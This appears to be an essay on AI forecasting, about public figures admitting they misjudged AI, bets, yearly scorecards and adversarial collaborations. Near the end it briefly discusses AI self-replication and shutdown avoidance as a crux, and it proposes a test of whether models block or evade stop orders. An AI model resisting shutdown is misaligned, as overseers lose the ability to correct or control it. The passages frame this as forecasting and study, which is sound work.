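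Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote, "I think they are close now." He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the answer, as Good Judgment does.

Good Judgment pointed out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. Its best remaining argument is about events with little data. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch told the New York Times that in such cases "machines are backward looking by definition". No score could refute that if it is taken literally, but the claim that machines forecast such events less accurately can be tested. In early 2026 the company said that the longer-range questions on ForecastBench, which require more judgment, were still pending.

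The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment warned in advance that if the design stayed the same, the new round would only "reset the clock" on the flaw. That objection is fair as long as Good Judgment doesn't advertise the result if the superforecasters win. It also proposed a contest in which people and AI systems would keep updating their forecasts on questions chosen by real decision-makers, and every forecast would be public. The proposal would be stronger if Good Judgment also specified how well an AI system would have to do to count as a superforecaster's equal.

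## Who has changed their mind in public, and what did it cost?

Some people whose claims about AI proved wrong admitted it, rather than blaming the test or asking for a harder one. François Chollet said he had been wrong about what existing systems could do, and the AI 2027 team said the same about its forecasting model. Five others made similar admissions, though each kept part of his old view.

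### Toys and minds

Nicholas Carlini, who studies machine learning security, treated language models as "fun toys" in talks between about 2018 and 2021. He thought they might help with single tasks such as translation but had no wider practical use. He still thought so after GPT-3, and even after Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and could explain jokes. He thought it obvious that a network trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

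Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." Language models had become extremely useful in his own work and had passed every limit he might have set for them, and he gave up his earlier claim about their usefulness completely. He would not be surprised if, within five years, they outdid experts at most mental work, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. He still believed that something fundamental would stop their rapid improvement, but admitted he had "no earthly idea what that limitation will be". That belief is too vague to test, as he acknowledged.

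Douglas Hofstadter, who had changed his mind about chess in 1996, later gave up a more basic belief. In 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was clueless, because it gave confident answers to nonsensical questions. A year later he told a podcast interviewer that the pace of progress had "caught me off guard" and that watching his core beliefs collapse was "a very traumatic experience". One of those beliefs concerned the human mind, which he now said was "not so mysterious and complex and impenetrably complex as I imagined" when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He also feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity. The change was less sudden than it looked, because he had expressed similar fears in private since at least 2014.

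Hofstadter still did not trust what the models wrote. The Decoder (2023) quotes a later statement in which he calls it "a deep mistake" to treat systems whose only access to the world is through text as perfectly reliable authorities on it. This is consistent with his view that the models are powerful, since a powerful system can still be unreliable.

### Two bets

Two other skeptics had bet money on their claims, which makes it clearer what they got wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria". In January 2023 he bet $500 that by January 2029 no AI would get A's on at least five of his six latest midterms. He made the bet with Matthew Barnett, who later wrote the critique of MIRI.

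About three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have placed fourth in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan said he would have expected a C that year and a B three years later. "Base rates have clearly failed me", he wrote. He first thought GPT-4 had seen the answers on his blog, but friends assured him it had no new training data. He checked by giving it a more recent exam, as he describes in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023).

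He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Traders later put his chance at 7% in the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. He has given much less ground on AI's wider effects. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon and expects its full effect to take decades, as with electricity or the internet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he scoffs at the idea that AI will destroy the world, and he has bet against the world ending by 2030. He can consistently keep those views, because a good exam score is little evidence about either question.

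Barnett had also underestimated how fast AI would progress. He and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had bet against people who expected faster advances. When the bet was going badly, Barnett wrote that "my AI timelines were simply too long".

Besiroglu did better against Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. In March 2025 Litt was mocking AI hype on social media when Besiroglu proposed a bet. Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 AI could write, on its own, papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt staked $750 that it couldn't. At those odds, the bet made sense for Litt only if he thought his chance of winning was above 75%.

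In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quoted a new statement in which Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." He said he had misjudged even the models that already existed, and that the mistake showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content, "which was largely cautious". He took responsibility for the impression he had given, though he could have pointed to that cautious wording in his defense.

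Litt conceded in August, more than three years early. The *Annals* had not accepted any paper by AI, but OpenAI had just announced that its model Astra had produced significant new results on several long-standing problems. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explained that he had expected models to do mathematics more as humans do, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, their best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do, and they used superhuman strengths to make up for missing skills. He still thought they lacked many human skills, but he now expected this to hold them back less than he had supposed.

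By September Litt had moved further. In *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he assumed that AI would soon surpass people at most or all of mathematics. He argued that the world would then need more mathematicians than ever, because people don't come to understand an answer just because a machine has produced it.

### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake and expected too much of AI. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Ten years have now passed, and radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had increased its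 radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to New Savanna (2025), a blog that excerpted the article, he now agreed with a doctor who expected people and AI to work together.

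Hinton admitted he was wrong about the date and narrowed his claim to image analysis. But even the narrower claim doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, which would make sense only if analyzing images were nearly the whole job. The economist David Autor pointed out in the same article that radiologists "do a lot more than reading scans".

The mistake may have harmed people other than Hinton. A young doctor wrote in The New Republic that he knew "at least a few people" who had chosen other careers because of such predictions, and that the country now had its largest shortage of radiologists ever. His knowing a few such people isn't enough evidence that the predictions caused the shortage. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, well after the five years had passed.

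Carlini, Hofstadter, Caplan and Litt came to think AI was more capable than they had believed. Michael Osborne admitted that he had overestimated AI's part in misinformation and became less worried, but only about that harm.

### Why such statements are rare

A commentator can lose readers by sounding less sure. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that the surest way to build a following is to take positions that "leave no room for doubt". Provocative views attract attention, which encourages the writer to be more provocative, until the view becomes "an identity, a personal brand" rather than an opinion that can change. He says people with more nuanced views get no reaction or are scorned by both sides. This is one observer's impression, without data, but it would explain why the best-known people on each side are often the most certain.

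To see what happens to someone who is wrong for decades, Luu also looked up Paul Ehrlich. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's food production soared instead. In 2015 Ehrlich said his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". Luu had expected him to credit his warnings with preventing the famine, or to call the escape lucky. Ehrlich remained a public figure for half a century, which suggests that people can refuse to revise their claims and lose very little.

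Opponents can also make an admission unpleasant. When the economist Tyler Cowen lost a bet with Caplan about unemployment, he complained that such bets end up being about "the relative status of the people in question". Readers of Caplan's *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (2016) disagreed about whether Caplan had gloated. One said that Cowen's complaint sounded like sour grapes because he had not made it before he lost. After Caplan admitted his surprise at GPT-4, a commenter cited the admission to criticize AI skeptics in general for pointing to harder questions whenever a model answered the old ones. Litt got a kinder reception on Marginal Revolution, a blog that Cowen co-writes, which called his statement "very interesting".

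Money can discourage people from revising their claims, since a writer's subscribers may be paying for a particular view and a company's investors for a particular promise. It can also make a sincere revision look bought. Carlini disclosed that he was about to start work at Anthropic, so his new admiration for language models could look self-interested. His essay offers some evidence that it wasn't, because he gives the possibility of a plateau as much attention as rapid progress, and even speculates that Anthropic had not released its largest model because it was "just not that impressive". Luu notes that many AI skeptics dismiss anyone who answers them as a self-interested liar. Readers who assume this will learn nothing from a revision by anyone who works in AI.

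### What scientists think of colleagues who admit error

Researchers have studied fear for one's reputation more directly than the other reasons. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had repeated a study and failed to find the same effect. Some imagined the study was their own, and others imagined it was a colleague's. In half of the stories, the original scientist then posted online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", and in the other half, the scientist still thought the effect was real.

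Participants then answered 15 questions, such as whether they would suspect the scientist of questionable methods. Those who imagined their own study predicted how other scientists would answer. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means a worse reputation.

| Subject of the questions | Colleague admits error | Colleague doesn't | Expected after admitting one's own error | Expected after not admitting it |
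|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original finding | 2.04 | 2.55 | 2.74 | 3.01 |
| Suspicion of other work | 2.05 | 2.27 | 3.04 | 2.86 |
| Scientific reputation | 2.03 | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.83 |
| Social reputation | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| All questions | 2.09 | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.90 |

Participants rated colleagues who admitted error more favorably overall, by about half a standard deviation. Most of the benefit was in ratings of the finding itself and of the person's standing as a scientist, and the difference in social reputation could easily be chance. Participants also expected other scientists to judge them more harshly than they said they would judge a colleague. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage. But people may understate how harshly they would judge others, in which case scientists' fears are more accurate than these results imply.

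Participants in the experiment only imagined a failed replication, so no real reputations were at stake. Most were psychologists, many of them recruited through Twitter, where support for repeating old studies may have been unusually strong. No group imagined a successful study, so the results can't show how much a failed replication harms a reputation. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites other research suggesting that scientists' fears may be well-founded. Both findings could be right if a failed replication hurts a scientist's reputation and admitting the error limits the harm.

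The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to name one of their published findings that they no longer trusted because of their own mistakes. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project's website got about 4,700 page views and that public comment was overwhelmingly positive, but that psychologists submitted only 13 statements. In one, Christopher Chabris said he no longer trusted his 1992 study of 16 chess masters because he and his co-author had analyzed the data in many ways and reported the most favorable result.

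Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists, and 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Only 17% of the cases respondents described were public. Among those who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 24% worried about how others would see the admission. The respondents were volunteers, so the true figures may differ, and people may not like to admit fearing for their reputation. Still, the answers suggest that doubt and inconvenience keep more scientists silent than fear does.

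### Would an audience be as forgiving?

A public commentator is judged by followers who often share the belief he would be giving up. The scientists in the experiment had no particular loyalty to the failed finding, and scientists are expected to follow the evidence. The experiment therefore suggests that a skeptic who admits error would keep the respect of researchers, but it is weak evidence of how subscribers would react.

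Fetterman and Sassenberg describe older experiments that are closer to a public argument. In the 1970s, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that onlookers thought less of people who admitted they were wrong in a short debate, while the opponents who had persuaded them thought better of them. If that holds for AI, opponents would be more forgiving than the audience. But the people in those experiments gave in very easily, and in an unpublished study, Fetterman and another colleague found that someone who admitted error in a Facebook argument made a better impression.

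The five men who changed their minds about AI seem to have lost little beyond Litt's $750 and some embarrassment. This is weak evidence that admitting error does little harm, because none of them made his living mainly by arguing for the position he gave up. Caplan, Hofstadter and Litt were professors, Carlini had a new job, and Hinton had a Nobel Prize. People who would lose their income by admitting a change of mind are less likely to admit it, so we seldom see what they would have lost. A better test would compare many commentators' subscriptions and invitations before and after they admitted a mistake with those of commentators who made similar mistakes and kept quiet.

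## Which practices make it easier to admit error?

Litt and Caplan had bet on their claims before they admitted misjudging AI, so each had already agreed on what would count as being wrong. People who haven't done that can usually find a way to interpret their words that makes them right. Bets, scorecards and a few other practices make this harder. Nobody has compared these practices in a controlled trial, so the evidence is a small number of cases.

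### Bets

Before two people can bet on a disagreement, they have to turn a vague claim into a test that judges with opposing views would score the same way. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published a list of ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

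At odds of 10 to 1, someone who cared only about the money would have to be more than 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. At one point forecasters gave him a 17% chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. That promise makes losing matter less, but it also makes the odds weaker evidence of how sure Brundage was.

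The two men will agree on a panel of judges. The judges can count a task as done even if nobody has attempted it, provided they think AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The table lists the tasks, the people whose abilities each one requires, and what the judges would probably have to decide if they met in December 2026.

| Task | Level | Main open question |
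|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Ordinary adult | Does the AI invent anything? |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | How few errors count as "reliably"? |
| Write obituaries and short biographies as good as the New York Times's | Ordinary adult | Does every statement have a reliable source? |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Do successes on a few games extend to most? |
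| Write persuasive legal briefs | Expert | Are all the cited cases real? |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | Is the code really free of bugs? |
| Write a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize | The very best | Is the writing good enough? |
| Write a screenplay that could win an Oscar | The very best | Is the writing good enough? |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | The very best | How much human guidance is too much? |
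| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | The very best | Can AI do it for 20 papers out of 20? |

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (September 2026) wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He is a party to the bet and did not go through the tasks one by one. For at least three of them, the evidence is more favorable to AI than he suggested.

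The video game task looks closest to being met. GPT-6 Astra mastered the small games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions later in the month that Marcus wrote. Results on commercial games are more mixed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. In another project, AI agents won six of ten runs of Slay the Spire at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels up. The bet requires only "the basics", so the judges might accept wins at the lowest level.

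The word "reliably" causes the difficulty with code. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes AI agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler, "not perfectly, but better than most people expected". Of 19 programming tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four consistently. Redwood Research forecast that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at some easily checked tasks that take people years, but 90% of the time only at tasks that take hours or days.

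Marcus and Brundage changed the mathematics task after announcing the bet. Daniel Litt had raised concerns about the task and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who first framed it. Under the amended rule, the judges will use only proofs that rest on results in libraries of formal mathematics, or within a few pages of them. The exact number of pages hasn't been announced. The change was meant to make the task easier, but the AI must also get all 20 papers right. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would pass only about 36% of the time. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Alpöge wrote in Lean. That proof makes the task look much more achievable, but Claude and Alpöge were formalizing their own argument.

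Even if AI does all seven of the other tasks, Brundage still needs it to produce a prizeworthy book, screenplay or discovery. A discovery seems most likely, given the year's proofs in mathematics. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem can be "Nobel-caliber" and whether the AI proved it with "little or no human involvement". Detailed terms have left less to argue about, but the result could still depend on how the judges interpret those phrases.

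### Bets that people conceded early

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu responded to a post that gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They thought this was far too high, and offered to bet at even odds that at most one of seven events would happen before 2026 (*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*). The events included a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark, a training run on $1 billion of hardware, and a robot that could unload a dishwasher as fast as a person.

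Two people accepted the bet. Barnett said in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the deadline. Barnett explained that even if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. After going through the events one by one, he decided that it had been a bad bet even for someone who expected slow progress, because scores on some of the benchmarks were already rising fast. This review would have helped him more if he had done it before offering the bet.

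The bet also tested a narrower claim than the one that provoked it. AI can do well on exams without being extremely dangerous, so losing the bet did not show that the alarming post was right. A commenter also pointed out that people who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to bet, since they couldn't spend their winnings.

Scott Alexander's bet with a reader called Vitor also relied on a test that couldn't settle the underlying disagreement. Alexander had written that image generators' mistakes with complicated requests would probably disappear after "a few months of future research". Vitor replied that these mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them might be as hard as building human-level AI. In *My Bet*, Alexander gave himself three years, so winning would not show that his original forecast of a few months was right. A correct picture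 also wouldn't show whether the generator had a model of the world or didn't need one to draw it. Vitor could lose the bet and keep his belief, unless he had said beforehand that he would give it up.

Company accounts are easier to judge than pictures. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as any one of three events by the end of 2026: OpenAI's yearly revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's revenue from data centers falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, gave it about a 25% chance, and his opponent gave it about 4%. Both therefore expected Remmelt to lose, so a loss would hardly embarrass him. The test is clear, but it would miss a collapse in share prices if revenue held up, and people would call that a crash too.

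Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt all conceded early, which suggests that a bet can make it easier to admit error. But people who agree to bet may already be more willing than most to admit they were wrong. Others decline to bet. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person "probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 he predicted that by the end of 2027 it would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk $1 million both times and got no reply.

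### Yearly scorecards

A forecaster who can't find an opponent can still publish a scorecard. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, made dozens of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up "pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall.

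Brooks leaves the original wording and dates of his predictions in place and adds his comments alongside. He had expected that by 2025 people would be using conversational agents that remember long-term context, and wrote, "I was too optimistic." He also admits he did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. He had nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, and said he was right to leave that out because he knew nothing about the subject.

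Many of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so a long delay can't make them wrong. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when the years arrive. To judge his sense of timing, a reader would also need the latest dates he thought likely.

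In 2025 he added a grade called "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have arrived early but isn't what its promoters promised. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which sometimes get instructions from people in a control room. The distinction is reasonable, but it also lets him avoid marking a prediction as wrong. He had predicted that truly driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he agreed to count taxis with remote human help, which made the prediction more likely to fail. He then declared it correct 18 months early, because he couldn't see how Waymo would grow from about ten cities to 50 in a year. He is probably right, but until the date arrives his declaration is another forecast.

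In the same post, Brooks dropped the long tables of comments from future scorecards, which will make them easier to read but harder to check. He will also track five newer predictions for the decade to 2036. One is that language models able to explain which data led to their answers will be "key" to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. That prediction will be much harder to grade than one about a number of cities.

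Scorecards can improve later forecasts too. The AI Futures Project found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and used that figure to work out new dates for its story. If that pace continued, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027.

### Who should do the grading?

One of Brooks's grades shows the risk of grading oneself. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning", which means training neural networks with many layers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counted the prediction as correct because the next big thing arrived in 2023, though he admitted he had no idea it would be language models. But language models are deep neural networks, as he explains in the same post. A stricter grader would say that nothing beyond deep learning had emerged yet.

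An opponent would probably have caught this, but opponents have biases of their own. Oliver Habryka gave Marcus less than half marks for predictions that Marcus considered almost all correct, and each had a point on some of them. An outside organization may be more neutral, but it still has to choose what to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and marked four as missed. It selects "the loudest public predictions", so its results don't show that most AI forecasts fail.

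AI models can help grade forecasts, but their answers need checking. When Ajeya Cotra graded her forecasts for 2026, the first answer from Fable, one of the models she used, was that AI could already make a coherent four-minute video with a plot and at least two characters. She asked for the best examples, and the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

Prediction markets have to settle thousands of questions a month, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compares how two of them do it. At Kalshi, a staff member decides. At Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. This rewards people for voting with the majority. Voters can usually expect the majority to choose the correct answer, but when a question's wording is unclear, a voter who wants to keep his coins has to guess how others will vote.

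For a single forecaster, it is probably best to publish two grades for each prediction, the forecaster's own and a critic's, both with reasons. Readers can then focus on the predictions where the grades differ. A jointly chosen panel, like Marcus and Brundage's, is better when a single verdict is needed, but it takes more work.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists. They read, argued and made forecasts over eight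 weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people miserable within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
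| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Participants' views on catastrophe hardly converged, and argument explains only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

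The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's main cruxes were about AI safety research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that actually sought power. The skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. No result due by 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

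The participants weren't necessarily stubborn, since the event they disagreed about lay decades away and nobody had yet been proved wrong. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so either side could less plausibly claim that the other had never understood the arguments. But the project was small, and the concerned participants came through its funder and the effective altruism movement, so they may not be typical of people who worry about AI.

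Adversarial collaborations that collect new data seem to refine people's views more often than they overturn them. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology. They rarely gave up their original theory, but often gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better. The answers probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

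### Research papers

Researchers can keep their findings from becoming false when a better model appears by putting the model and test date in the summary, where people who cite the paper will see them, and by using "cannot" only for arguments that cover every model of a kind. "GPT-4 did not solve these problems" remains true after a later model solves them, but "language models cannot solve these problems" may be false before it reaches print. Kambhampati's group promptly retested a new model and reported its improvement, but began the paper's title with *LLMs Still Can't Plan*.

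Retesting is easier if authors publish their questions. Davis and Marcus released all 157 of their GPT-3 tests, so anyone could rerun them. Apple's researchers did not release their problems containing irrelevant remarks, so the people who later checked the result had to write new ones. But published questions can end up in training data, so authors should also keep some private. A retest should include the questions that the old model passed and run each several times, because chance alone can otherwise look like progress.

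The drawback of careful wording is that a paper reporting only what one model did makes no prediction about the next. Authors who believe a failure will last should say so in a separate sentence, with a date and a probability, so that readers can reject the prediction and still accept the experiment.

### What audiences can do

Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. If that holds more widely, an admission of error matters most to the people who used to agree with the person making it. Readers who treat it as a betrayal, or opponents who gloat over it, discourage further admissions. Readers can acknowledge the mistake and still give credit, for example by saying that Barnett's forecast was poor and that he was right to concede it early.

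Readers should also check whether the original claim is quoted in full. When Brooks summarized his prediction about the next big thing in AI, he left out the words "beyond deep learning", and whether he was right depends on them. Marcus quoted both of Musk's predictions in full and concluded that Musk had only pushed back the date. Readers can therefore see that this is roughly fair but not exact. The 2024 prediction began with "My guess is" and covered intelligence in general, while the 2026 one had no hedge and covered only digital work.

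The hardest habit is to judge allies by the same standard as opponents. Readers who share Marcus's doubts should ask him which of the ten tasks he checked, just as they would ask a company that claimed to have solved all ten. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with the same 18 months of progress. Most, including Todd, had expected too little, while the company leaders had expected slightly too much. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The comparison is a good model, though Todd chose the forecasts, and the conclusion suits someone who had argued that AGI might arrive by 2030.

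### Two claims, rewritten

A common skeptical claim is that language models will never be reliable enough to write serious software alone. A skeptic could put it this way:

> If someone runs the following test on the leading publicly sold AI systems by the end of 2028, I give a 70% chance that none will pass. Programmers who don't work for the system's maker describe 20 new programs in plain English, each needing at least 10,000 lines of original code. The system writes all 20 without human help, and a separate team spends a week looking for faults in each. The system passes if at least 18 programs do everything in their descriptions. I am now 60% sure that language models need a new design before they can be reliable. If no system passes, I will raise that to 75%. If one passes, I will lower it to 25% and say that I was wrong about software. If nobody runs the test, I will draw no conclusion.

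A common danger claim is that AI will escape human control. Nobody can wait until 2100 to grade it, so its author needs an earlier test:

> I think there is a 25% chance that AI will take control from people by 2100. I want an independent group to run a test by the end of 2028. The group would give the best public models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 1,000 ordinary office tasks each, and order each model to stop partway through every task. The companies must not see the tasks in advance, and nothing in the instructions may give a model a reason to continue. If the group does this, I give a 40% chance that at least one model will block or evade the order in ten or more tasks. If that happens, I will raise my estimate from 25% to 40%. If it doesn't, I will lower it to 15% and say that I overestimated how soon models would resist shutdown. If nobody runs the test, I will stay at 25%.

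The numbers in each claim have to fit together. The two possible conclusions, weighted by how likely the author thinks each result is, must average out to the author's present belief:

0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% = 25%

If the worried author promised to move to 40% after a bad result but stay at 25% after a good one, the average would be 31%, which is above the current 25%. That author should either raise the estimate now or be willing to lower it after a good result.

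Some people doubt that a single figure such as 25% is meaningful. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It compares the problem to rolling a die with a star on one side and three other sides that may or may not have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and no single number conveys that. The worried author could therefore give a range, such as 10% to 40%, and say how each result would move both ends. A range is more honest if the author can't choose a number, but a very wide one would commit the author to almost nothing.

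Each author should also ask an opponent to give their own estimates before anyone runs the test. If an optimist also gives a 40% chance that a model will resist shutdown, the result can't show which of them is the better forecaster. They would need a test on which their estimates differ.
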